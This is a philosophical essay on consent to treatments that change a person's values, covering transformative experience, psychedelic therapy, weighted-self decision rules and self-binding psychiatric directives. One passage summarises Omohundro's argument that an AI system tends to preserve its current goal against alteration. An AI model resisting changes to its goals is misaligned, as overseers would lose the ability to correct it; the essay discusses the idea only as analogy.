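Beeker and colleagues think that stimulation is more likely to increase a depressed patient's autonomy than to reduce it. Depression can leave her able to decide but too drained to act on her decisions, and stimulation may restore her energy. On this view, a choice she makes with the device off mainly reflects her depression. But she may have been ill for many years. In one of the larger studies they cite, patients had been in their current depressive episode for an average of 10.8 years. Someone who had been well for only six months after that could hardly tell her doctors which state was her usual one.

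## Whether one can know enough to consent

The lawyer has never lived with the values the compassion pill would give her, whereas the man who chose the psychiatric ward had already lived with his stimulator both on and off. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people in the lawyer's position cannot choose rationally in the usual way, because they could learn what they need to know only by undergoing the change. If Paul is right, the lawyer may be unable to understand what she is agreeing to, and informed consent requires that understanding.

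### Paul's argument

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers you a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it, but that you would have to become a vampire to understand why. You can't find out beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what you care about.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. Tasting an unfamiliar fruit for the first time may be an example. An experience is personally transformative if it changes someone's core preferences or her idea of who she is. A transformative experience is both, and Paul's main real-life example is having a first child.

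Such experiences are a problem for the standard account of rational choice. On that account, a person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. But often much of what she wants to know about an outcome is what it would be like to live through it. If she cannot imagine that, Paul argues, she cannot give the outcome a value, so she cannot calculate the option's total. Even if she could, the personal change would leave her not knowing whether to use her present values or the ones she was about to acquire.

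The lawyer already knows something about compassion. She has sat up all night with a friend whose marriage was ending, and can imagine feeling like that more often. She will find it harder to imagine not minding about the partnership. When she pictures herself at the free legal clinic, hearing that a rival has been promoted, she feels a pang, but it comes from her present ambition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul distinguishes between projecting one's present self into a future situation and experiencing it from the future self's point of view. The lawyer needs her future self's point of view, but she can only imagine the clinic from her present one.

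Some critics think Paul exaggerates how little people can know about such experiences in advance. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, and Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if the earlier experience was similar enough, parenthood is not transformative for that person. By the same reasoning, the pill might be fully transformative for a colleague who has never felt much for anybody, but only partly so for the lawyer.

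### Asking people who have taken the pill

The lawyer could ask other users. *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity* (Black, Forsberg and Skelton, 2023) quotes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that not knowing how much one will value an outcome is just another kind of uncertainty, and that statistics about other people can reduce it. Suppose 80% of users value their lives after taking the pill at 8 out of 10, and the other 20% at 3. The expected value of taking it is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. If the lawyer values life without the pill at 6, she should take it, even though she can't imagine either result.

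The lawyer would have to be sure that the figures applied to her. Sarah Moss raises this problem using childbirth. If half of all mothers find it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do, a woman who may decline one cannot conclude that her chance is a half. Similarly, perhaps only half of the pill's most ambitious users end up at 8, and the other half at 3. Their expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the lawyer should refuse if she is one of them. She may not know whether she is, or which of her traits matter.

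Paul objects that the lawyer can learn from a statistic that she will be happy without learning what that happiness will be like, and she may want to know this before giving up something she loves. That seems a good reason to want more information, but a weak reason to call the choice irrational. Patients sensibly agree to operations because of survival figures, though few can imagine the recovery.

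The change in values is a more serious problem. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they see. It would be rational to look. But people who look into the box keep the tastes they had before, whereas the pill's users rate their lives by values the pill gave them. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, compares this to lobotomy. Even if everyone who had one seemed content afterwards, that would be no reason to have one. Better surveys could fix the problem about ambitious users, but not this one. It is also unclear whether a rating of 8 from a compassionate person and a 6 from an ambitious one are on the same scale.

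### Choosing for other reasons

The lawyer could ignore what her new life would be like and decide on other grounds. Paul accepts that this can be appropriate, for instance when a choice has moral stakes. This matters more for moral bioenhancement than for parenthood, because the pill is meant largely to benefit other people. The lawyer does not need to know how it feels to be gentle with a trainee to know that the trainee would prefer it. She can also predict that she will earn less. But she must still decide how much her trainees' comfort counts against ten years' work, and the pill changes the weight she gives to each.

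Agnes Callard thinks that people can act rationally for the sake of something they do not yet fully appreciate. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur cannot yet taste what connoisseurs taste, but her dim idea that there is something worth tasting gives her a reason to start learning. The lawyer's wish to be kinder fits this description well, so on Callard's account she has a reason to want that effect of the pill. She has no such reason to want the loss of ambition that comes with it, because she does not aspire to care less about her career.

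Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery. The lawyer would ask whether she wants to find out what the new life is like and who she would become, instead of whether that life will be better. She can rationally take the pill if she wants to find out, or refuse it if she would rather go on being who she is. This makes informed consent look much more attainable, because she only has to understand that she will change in ways she cannot fully foresee, which her doctor can easily explain. It also protects people who refuse, since the fact that most users are glad they took the pill would not by itself show that the lawyer was failing to see her own good.

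But curiosity is an odd reason to make a decision that affects other people. A couple who had a baby mainly to find out what parenthood was like would seem to have overlooked the baby's interests. Callard objects that the desire for discovery also gives no way to rank one discovery above another. The lawyer would have learned just as much from the pill that made her colleague more ruthless as from the compassion pill, so if she prefers compassion, she must have some other reason, which has to come from the values she has now.

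Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about such decisions before Paul, doubted that people could make them rationally. She thought they could still act reasonably by changing gradually and keeping the option to reverse course, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Paul's examples are mostly irreversible, but the compassion pill wears off within a month. The lawyer could take it for a while, stop as planned, wait for her old values to return and then decide, remembering both lives.

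A temporary trial of the pill would give the lawyer most of the knowledge that Paul says she lacks, but it might not help her much. Once she was off the pill and ambitious again, she would remember being happy at the clinic and not caring who made partner, and the memory might horrify her. If she had decided while still taking the pill, the same facts might have delighted her. A trial would therefore resolve only one of Paul's two difficulties, because she would learn what the change is like but still not know which set of values she should use to judge it.

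### What a patient has to understand

Black and colleagues distinguish information about what will happen as a result of a medical decision from information about what it will be like for the patient. They find that in leading English cases on the refusal of life-prolonging treatment, judges asked adults to understand only what would happen. The judges seem to have asked more of adolescents.

In three cases from the 1990s, Jehovah's Witnesses under 16 refused blood transfusions that they needed to survive. The boy in the first, known as E, was intelligent and calm and knew that he might die. The judge ruled that he lacked capacity because he did not grasp the pain and fear he would suffer, or how upset he would be to see his family's distress. Yet the judge had decided not to ask E whether he knew how frightening the struggle for breath would be, and E's doctor had not thought it necessary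 to spell this out. It seems unfair to fault E for not understanding something that the adults around him preferred not to discuss.

Ms B, an adult with a spinal cord injury, wanted her doctors to stop her mechanical ventilation. One of her consultants said that she could not give informed consent because she had never experienced a spinal rehabilitation unit and did not know what life after it would be like. In 2002 the judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, rejected this argument, saying "It is not possible to experience before choosing in many medical situations." By the consultant's reasoning, Ms B could not have given informed consent to entering the unit either, because she had not yet experienced it.

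Black and colleagues nevertheless think that what an option is like matters in principle for adults too. They interpret the capacity test as a test of whether someone can choose suitable means to what she values, and a person who has no idea how an outcome would feel is badly placed to do that. They consider a strict requirement, based on Paul's argument, that the patient know what each outcome is like from her own point of view. They also consider a weaker one, based on replies from Paul's critics, that the patient understand from testimony, statistics and similar experiences what she can expect each outcome to be like.

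The strict requirement would exclude hardly any adults, because the Mental Capacity Act requires incapacity to result from an impairment of the mind or brain. If nobody can know beforehand what dying is like, a patient's ignorance of it does not result from such an impairment. The weaker requirement would exclude more people, because an impairment could stop someone from following what other patients had said. Black and colleagues see a case for leaving it out for adults, who are free to have children without anyone checking whether they understand parenthood. They think the law may owe less deference to adolescents' decisions, which could justify requiring more of adolescents.

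They discuss only refusals of life-prolonging treatment and leave open whether their argument extends further. If it does, the lawyer can have capacity without knowing what it is like to have lost her ambition, but she must understand that she is likely to lose it. In a 2010 case about contraception, a judge held that a woman had to understand the immediate medical issues but did not have to foresee the realities of bringing up a child. A doctor could not use that ruling to treat a change of values as a remote social consequence of the compassion pill, because the pill is meant to change values.

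This seems the right standard for permission to go ahead. If the doctor had to wait until the lawyer knew what her new values were like, she could consent only after he had given them to her.

### Psychedelic treatment

Psychedelic therapy may be the closest medical parallel to the lawyer's decision. The patient takes a drug such as psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, and also has psychotherapy. Researchers are testing it for depression and other psychiatric conditions, and some countries let psychiatrists with special permission use psychedelics outside research. During a session, patients may feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved, or that they have learned something sacred they cannot put into words. In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs (2023) argues that these experiences are epistemically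 transformative. He also cites studies reporting lasting changes in patients' values, personality, beliefs and behaviour, which would make the treatment personally transformative too.

Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, surveyed people before and after a ceremony where they took a psychedelic. The questionnaire asked about the nature of reality, for example whether the mind is purely a product of the brain. Of the 866 participants, only about 122 were included in the comparisons over time. On average, these people had moved away from materialism, the view that everything is physical, after four weeks (*d* = 0.33) and further still after six months (*d* = 0.46). They had also moved towards panpsychism, the view that mind is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe. Among roughly 53 people taking a psychedelic for the first time,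 the shift away from materialism at six months was larger (*d* = 0.73).

The survey had no control group, and people who book a psychedelic ceremony may already be moving away from materialism. Timmermann and colleagues therefore put similar questions to patients in a randomised trial for depression, in which 30 received psilocybin therapy and 29 took escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant, for six weeks. Only the psilocybin group's beliefs shifted significantly (*d* = 0.45). But the difference between the groups was significant only on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.041), which looks only for a change in the predicted direction. It would not have been significant at the conventional 0.05 threshold on the more usual two-tailed test.

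The commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that Nayak and colleagues first found an increase in non-physicalist beliefs after a single psychedelic experience, but found little or no change in a later study that followed people over time. A patient could also give up materialism and keep the same values. She might decide that trees are conscious and still want the same job and love the same people. So the studies of metaphysical belief support warning patients that their outlook may change, but they don't show that their values will.

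Timmermann and colleagues also found that people who felt more emotionally in step with others at the ceremony tended to shift further, though this depended on how prone to conform they had been beforehand. The finding comes from a statistical model of survey answers, so it cannot prove that the group caused the shift. But psychedelics seem to make people more suggestible while the effects last. If a therapist has strong spiritual views and fills the room with images of the Buddha, the patient is consenting to the therapist's influence as well as the drug's, and ought to know that.

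### Fuller consent

In 2021 the bioethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti proposed an enhanced consent process for psilocybin, in which doctors would discuss possible changes in personality and worldview as well as the usual risks. Later writers largely agree that patients need such warnings. The review *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry* (2025) finds that many authors call for thorough disclosure, but that disclosure is difficult because both the session and any long-term change are unpredictable.

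Informed consent is meant both to give the doctor permission and to help the patient choose a treatment that suits her values. Jacobs accepts that enhanced consent, with its fuller disclosure, may achieve the first aim. But he argues that a patient who knows neither what the experience will be like nor what she will care about afterwards cannot judge whether the treatment is right for her.

Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that psychedelic therapy is an effective way to do it. A woman who has been severely depressed for ten years can know that she wants a different future without having a clear picture of it. Rachel McKinnon similarly thinks that someone who finds carrying on as before unbearable can rationally choose gender transition without knowing what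 it will be like.

This is a good reply for the depressed woman, and it shows that Jacobs overstates the problem. The woman can judge the treatment by at least one value she is unlikely to lose, since she will presumably still dislike being miserable. The reply does much less for the lawyer, who loves her career and is not trying to escape from anything. It also does not cover everything the depressed woman might care about. Suppose she is a convinced atheist who has written books against religion. She wants to get rid of her depression but would hate to become a mystic, and it does not reassure her that her mystical self might be perfectly happy.

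Her doctor cannot show her what such a conversion would be like, but he could go through the questionnaire that Timmermann and colleagues used and ask how she would feel about answering it differently in six months. If the idea appalled her, he could point out that escitalopram also treats depression, and that patients who took it in the trial showed no significant change in these beliefs.

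## Whether the old or the new values should decide

Suppose the lawyer's doctor could tell her everything the compassion pill would do, including how an evening at the free legal clinic would feel. She would no longer face Paul's problem of choosing an experience she cannot imagine, but she would still have to decide whether to judge the pill by her current values, the values it would give her, or some mixture of the two. Bricker (1980) observes in *Prudence* that a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another.

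### Judging by present values only

One answer is that only a person's present values count, because they are the only values she has to decide with. Her later values still matter as facts about the future. If she cares now about being happy at fifty, for example, she should find out what would make her happy at fifty.

This view doesn't tie people to their present tastes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Pettigrew recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to, since he would then eat it. The joke works because the brother wants to enjoy his food in the future as well as now, and learning to like broccoli would help.

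The philosopher Krister Bykvist points out in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) that people want some things only on the condition that they will still want them later. Many people, for example, want to be married only if they would still want it once they were. But Bykvist holds honesty as an ideal, and he wants to be honest in the future even if he has by then become dishonest and no longer cares. The lawyer's ambition could be of either kind. If she wants the partnership only for as long as she goes on wanting it, she loses little by ceasing to want it. But if she thinks it worth having whatever she later feels, then by her present values she loses something of value by taking the pill.

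The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example. Somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die, and he knows that if he wanted to kill them he probably would. Telling him that he would enjoy the killing and be glad he had taken the pill would only horrify him more.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a goal will usually try to keep that goal. The system chooses actions by how well they promote its present goal, and a later version of itself with a different goal would stop promoting that goal. In one of his examples, an arsonist alters a system that values books so that it enjoys burning them. By the system's original values, this change is about the worst thing that could happen. Omohundro allowed exceptions, such as a system whose goal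 includes having a different goal. His reasoning also applies to people, to the extent that they choose actions in the same way.

The trouble is that this argument applies to nearly everyone. A contented slave trader offered a pill that would make him abhor slavery has the same reason to refuse as Gandhi. He foresees that he would free his captives and lose his fortune, which would be a disaster by his present values. We approve of Gandhi's refusal because we share his opposition to killing, not because people are generally wise to keep the values they have. Pettigrew wants a theory that lets people escape their current values "lest a certain sort of parochialism or conservatism sets in". Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite him and Paul when they argue against freezing people's preferences.

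Judging by present values may not protect even Gandhi if the change comes slowly. In a 2012 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him one per cent less reluctant to murder. He could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be very peaceful, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again and, being slightly less peaceful, has slightly less reason to refuse. If he considers only the next pill each time, he could become a murderer, although he would have refused a single pill that made him one. To avoid this, he has to foresee the later offers before he accepts the first.

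### When present values favour a change

People often have reasons to change that come from the values they already have. Weakness of will is the clearest case. A drug that dulled the landlord's unease around foreigners would help him do what he already values. Pettigrew understands temptation in a similar way. Someone who takes another chocolate may still value her health more than the pleasure, but an urge has stopped her from acting on those values.

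It can be hard to tell whether someone is being weak or has changed her mind. Pettigrew discusses Bill, an atheist who has always valued facing death without religious comfort but who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Bill's present values count against calling a priest if he is only giving in to temptation, but in favour if he has really converted. He therefore can't use the present-values view to decide until he knows which has happened.

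Second-order desires can also favour a change. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness and thinks joking a waste of time, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity. He knows that he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail, so he has a reason to see her. Pettigrew attributes to Edna Ullmann-Margalit something close to a general rule that people should defer to their second-order desires.

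Pettigrew doubts that the rule works. Giang could also end the conflict by giving up his wish to be more frivolous, and Pettigrew sees no general reason why the second-order desire should take priority. The pill might also turn the lawyer's pride in her drive into shame, and she would then have to ask again which attitude to go by.

Someone might also suspect that her values are mistaken and treat her later values as evidence, much as she would treat a second opinion. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks that tomorrow she is equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 65% confident now. If values are beliefs about what is objectively good, the principle should apply to them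 too.

Pettigrew rejects that theory because he thinks it requires an implausibly extreme objectivism about value. Even if the theory is true, a person should defer to her later beliefs only if she will acquire them by learning something. She should not buy a lottery ticket today because a pill would make her certain tomorrow that it was the winner. The compassion pill might change the lawyer's beliefs partly by teaching her something and partly without doing so. She would learn something new about a trainee if the pill made her notice that the trainee was close to tears, but not if she had already noticed and the pill only made it bother her more.

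Agnes Callard developed her account of how people acquire values in *Aspiration* (2018), partly to answer a dilemma. A new value that follows from what a person already cares about hardly seems new, but if it does not follow, the person seems to have no reason to acquire it. Callard replies that people acquire values gradually, acting on what she calls proleptic reasons, which they know to be incomplete. A student who does not yet love classical music takes a class to learn to appreciate it, and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. She can say something about why the music is worth the trouble, but she expects to have a better answer by the end of the course. She therefore treats her later self as the better judge, and her reason for doing so is something she values now.

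However, Callard's student can find out, by working to appreciate the music, that there is less in it than she hoped. The lawyer would skip that work by taking the pill. A dim sense of something valuable can also mislead. For example, a lonely teenager might join a gang because he glimpses something good in its loyalty, and come to appreciate that loyalty fully.

None of these reasons applies to the lawyer's loss of ambition. If her present values alone count, that loss can only be a drawback she accepts in order to become more compassionate.

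### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew would count the later lawyer's values too. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, each with its own utilities, numbers that measure how strongly that self values an outcome. For each option, he multiplies every self's utility by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the results. The person should choose the option with the highest total. If she were unsure what would happen, she would also multiply by probabilities based on her present beliefs, but here she knows the effects.

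We can set her past selves aside for now and suppose that each later self scores only the life it would actually be living.

| Option | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer takes the compassion pill | 4 | 9 |
| Lawyer refuses it | 6 | 6 |
| Gandhi takes the murder pill | −100 | 10 |
| Gandhi refuses it | 6 | 6 |

Let *w* be the weight on the present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the later one. Taking the compassion pill scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*. Refusing scores 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*), which is 6 whatever the weight. Taking the pill scores higher when 9 − 5*w* is greater than 6, which means *w* is below 0.6. If the lawyer weights her two selves equally, she should take it, by 6.5 to 6. If she gives her present self 0.7, she should refuse, by 6 to 5.5. Setting *w* to 1 gives the view that only present values count.

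For Gandhi, taking the pill scores −100*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 110*w*, which exceeds 6 only when *w* is below 4/110, or about 0.036. To favor taking it, he would have to give more than 96% of the weight to the values of a man he would regard as a monster. So the rule can explain why Gandhi should refuse without implying that everyone else should stay as they are.

### Choosing the weights

The answer now depends on *w*, and Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on it. Some natural choices of *w* give bad results. Suppose Gandhi expects to live for another thirty years and gives equal weight to his present self and to one self for each of those years. His present self then gets 1/31, or about 0.032, and he ought to take the murder pill. Even an equal split between two selves would favour the pill if the killer valued his new life highly enough, scoring it at more than 112 instead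 of 10.

He could also count his forty earlier years, all of them spent hating violence. The selves who oppose the pill would then have 41/71 of the weight, and he would refuse it. Pettigrew thinks past desires should count for something, though many philosophers think they should count for nothing. He describes Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her, and who lets her grandmother's wishes tip her towards going to university. That seems a good reason. The lawyer might feel that she owes something similar to the younger self who worked all those weekends for the partnership. But counting the past also helps the slave trader, since his earlier selves all approved of slavery.

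Pettigrew mainly suggests giving more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one. He takes the idea from Derek Parfit, who thought that shared memories, beliefs and values often matter more than being strictly the same person. Parfit's example was a young Russian nobleman afraid of losing his ideals. Under this approach, a later self's values count for less the further they are from the present self's on the matters at stake. The killer would get hardly any weight, and even less if he became more enthusiastic. The compassionate lawyer would get much more, because she still loves her friends and believes in the law.

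This deals with the murderer, but it does not settle whether the lawyer's present self should have 0.5 or 0.7, and her decision depends on the answer. It also brings back much of the conservatism that Pettigrew wanted to avoid, because a man who abhors slavery is about as distant from the slave trader as the killer is from Gandhi.

Pettigrew considers another rule, which would give no weight to selves whose values are impermissible. Under it, the killer would have no say. Presumably the slave trader as he is now would have none either, and the man he would become would decide. These are the right answers, but we reach them by judging which values are acceptable, and we can't make that judgment by weighting old values against new.

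### Putting two selves on one scale

The sum also assumes that the present lawyer's 4 and the later lawyer's 9 are on the same scale. Pettigrew would measure utilities by asking about gambles. The worst outcome the lawyer can think of scores 0 and the best scores 10. If she is indifferent between life at the clinic for certain and a 40% chance of the best outcome with a 60% chance of the worst, the clinic scores 4. One could question her again after the pill, but her answers would not show whether 10 stands for as much as it did before. If her later 9 is worth only 7 on the old scale, taking the pill scores 7 − 3*w* and is the better choice only when *w* is below a third.

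Economists sometimes assume that everybody's worst outcome is equally bad and everybody's best equally good. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures. Each new torture becomes the bottom of his scale and raises the score of everything above it, including lemon ice cream, though he likes it no more than before.

His own method compares differences in value. After the pill, the lawyer might judge that the value she places on her life at the clinic has risen by as much as the gap she once saw between winning the partnership and missing it. Two suitable comparisons like this would fix the scale. He thinks it is reasonable to ask this of people, but the lawyer would have to remember how much she once wanted something, not just that she wanted it. Ruth, the patient with the brain stimulator, could remember everything she had said in her other state and still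 dismiss it as cowardice. The lawyer also has to predict these comparisons before she takes the pill, so she would do better to treat her 9 as a rough guess.

### Pills that make people easy to please

A person who counts her later satisfaction when making a decision has a reason to change her values instead of the world. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. It applies to real choices as well as imaginary pills, because people can choose some of their future values by choosing a job. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training causes recruits to value conformity more.

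Pettigrew's worst case concerns a woman in an oppressive society who can either campaign for a modest improvement or learn to like things as they are. Suppose she gives equal weight to a past, a present and a future self. If she campaigns, all three score the improved society at 5. If she adapts, the first two score the unimproved society at 2, and the third scores it at whatever level of contentment she can reach. If that score is above 11, adapting has the higher average, so equal weighting implies that she should give up the campaign. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and it is one of his reasons for giving less weight to selves with distant values.

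However, a pianist who permanently loses the use of one hand may be wise to adapt by caring more about teaching and less about performing. The woman in the oppressive society, by contrast, could still change something, and contentment would remove her motive for trying. This difference cannot be seen from the utilities alone, since both women may end up equally pleased.

### Comparing lives from the inside

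Bykvist does not use weights. To find out which of two lives is better for someone, he compares how she would feel about each life if she were living it. He ignores how she would feel about either life while living the other.

Bykvist applies this to a bachelor who would regret either choice. If the bachelor marries, he will develop exacting standards, scoring his marriage at −2 and single life at a neutral 0. If he stays single, he will score single life at 6 and marriage at 8. Bykvist compares only the scores the man would give the life he is living, −2 for marriage and 6 for single life, and concludes that single life is better for him.

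An example from Pettigrew makes this way of comparing lives attractive. A cafeteria serves two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, and ends with the chocolate. You will prefer chocolate to sorbet either way, but the first menu is clearly better because you will love what you eat.

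For the pills, however, Bykvist's comparison is the weighted sum with *w* set to 0, so the lawyer's 9 beats her 6 and Gandhi's 10 beats his 6. Bykvist has a partial defence, because he is asking which life is better for the person living it, and a murderer's life might go well for him even if it is terrible for his neighbours. He also assumes that the attitudes he compares are rational, autonomous and authentic, which the killer's might not be. For simplicity, he supposes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each possible life. He therefore does not claim to have dealt with conflicts between earlier and later values, which are the whole difficulty with a pill that changes someone at thirty-four.

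### Opting without a rule

Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people could make such choices rationally, and thought that decision theory did not apply to them. In her essay *Big Decisions*, first published in 2006, she argues that decision theory suits ordinary decisions but not very small or very big ones, much as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. She calls a big decision "opting" when a person knowingly makes an irrevocable choice that will transform her, and remains aware of the life she turned down. She contrasts opting with converting, as the lawyer's brother did in church, and with drifting, in which someone takes one small step after another and is transformed without ever having decided to be.

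She and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser had earlier distinguished choosing, which a person does for a reason, from picking, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins of soup. She came to suspect that people's most important decisions may be closer to picking. The old and new selves each have reasons, but there may be no further set of values by which to decide between them.

That cannot be true of every transforming choice, because Gandhi is not picking when he turns down the murder pill. He doesn't need to settle on an exact weight, since any weight above about 4% for his present self gives the same answer. It is much more plausible for the lawyer. Her answer changes at a weight of 0.6, well within the range a sensible person might choose, or at a third if her later score is really 7. The compassion pill wears off, so she is not quite opting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, but she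 may think it through carefully and still find no better reason to take the pill than to refuse it. She could then reasonably toss a coin, though that would have been irrational if she had cared about the partnership above everything else.

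## Advance consent, later approval and the right to withdraw

The lawyer would consent to the pill based on her present values, but a year later she would approve of the result, or ask her doctor to stop, based on the values the pill gave her. Even if she decides by tossing a coin, he needs to know whether her present or later self can authorise the change, whether later approval can make up for missing consent, and who can stop the treatment.

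### Ulysses and the nobleman

Homer's Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them not to untie him, even if he begs. When he hears the song, he begs to be released, but they keep rowing.

Hardly anyone thinks Ulysses's crew wronged him by keeping him tied to the mast. If they had obeyed his pleas, he would have died, and once he was out of earshot he wanted to go home again, as he had before. Nothing he learned from the song made drowning a better idea. But suppose he were sailing to sack a town, and had the crew tie him up because he had heard that its envoys were persuasive. If the envoys row out and tell him how many children live there, and he begs his crew to turn back, they should listen to him, because he has learned a good reason not to attack.

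*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me", and says that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses. Parfit approves of her refusal because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her from it.

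Parfit's story doesn't show that the earlier self has any special authority, because the young man also has the better values. He is generous, while the older man wants to revoke the gift. Suppose instead that a young nobleman thinks peasants are born to serve. He fears that age will make him sentimental, so he signs a document that keeps the land in the family, and his wife promises not to let him revoke it. Twenty years later, he sees the peasants as his equals and begs her to let him give them the land. Most of us would want her to break her promise, because we side with the better values in both stories.

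Beck also finds a flaw in Parfit's reasoning. If promises attach to selves, one self can't bind another, yet the young man gives away land that only his later self will own. His wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And if her young husband has in effect died, her marriage vow has lapsed, and she is his widow and has no power over the document.

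The nobleman's plan requires his older self to be a different person, so that he can't release his wife from her promise, and also the same person, so that the younger man has the right to give away his estate. Anyone who thinks the lawyer's consent today permanently settles what a doctor may do to her faces the same difficulty. If the pill turns her into a different person, she can't consent on that person's behalf, and if she remains the same person, she can change her mind.

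### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder know from experience that they will refuse treatment during their next episode and regret it afterwards. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, lets them consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse. The Netherlands is one of the very few countries whose law provides for this, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). An act published in the Dutch official gazette (Staatsblad, 2006) allowed hospitals to admit and treat unwilling patients who had agreed to it while capable of deciding. The provisions took effect in 2008, and a new law on compulsory care updated them in 2020.

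Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, set out the current rules. Someone must assess the patient's capacity when she writes the directive. She must specify when it should take effect, what care she wants and for how long, when the document expires, and whom to contact. Before anyone treats her against her will, an independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise the treatment. To revoke the directive, she must meet the same conditions as when she made it, so she can't cancel it during an episode by tearing it up.

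In Germany, by contrast, people can revoke an advance directive without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because a German directive can refuse life-saving treatment, and revoking a refusal merely lets doctors treat the patient. How hard it should be to revoke an earlier decision seems to depend on whether it would be worse to wrongly accept the revocation or to wrongly reject it.

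Few Dutch patients have made a self-binding directive. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven who had, along with 13 professionals and a policy expert. Many valued being able to start treatment early, since the ordinary rules allow it only once the patient is dangerous. But the courts can be slow. A nurse practitioner said authorisation should take three days but took longer for one patient, although everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start immediately. It can also be hard to tell when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allows for "a bit of excitement", and she found it difficult to say where normal excitement ends and hypomania begins. Another patient's sister rang to warn that the patient was getting ill. Staff told her that nothing had been wrong the day before, but within a few weeks it was clear that she was right.

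These patients had all chosen to make a directive, so they probably liked the idea more than most. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses a 2017 online survey of a much larger group, 932 people with bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77%) said it was definitely or probably a good idea for a care plan to stand even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 463 (82%) were in favour, 65 were against and 37 were undecided.

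Among the 463 supporters, 411 said that illness distorted their thinking. One wrote that when depressed, "I want to die, when I'm not I don't." Another said that giving staff permission for detention, if necessary, "gives back the power to me". Of the 65 opponents, 33 had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Twenty-six thought that what a person wants when ill can still be valid, and 26 objected that overruling it would violate the person's rights or show too little respect. "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," one wrote. Another opponent said they enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital admission anyway.

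The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, including carers, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But among respondents who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents, so many supporters knew what compulsion involves. *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

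Most respondents seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once the patient had lost capacity, when her earlier decision would stand in for the one she could no longer make. Gergel and colleagues mention proposals to enforce a directive whether or not the patient still has capacity, or to put her long-term values above those she has when ill. The lawyer would need something like these proposals to bind herself, because she keeps her capacity on the pill. She also can't expect to regain her earlier values while she keeps taking it, whereas the bipolar patient expects to return in a few weeks to the values she held when she wrote her directive.

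### Being glad afterwards

Someone's later thanks don't necessarily justify treating her against her will, although people often defend such treatment by saying that she will be thankful. Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients did come to think that their involuntary treatment was justified.

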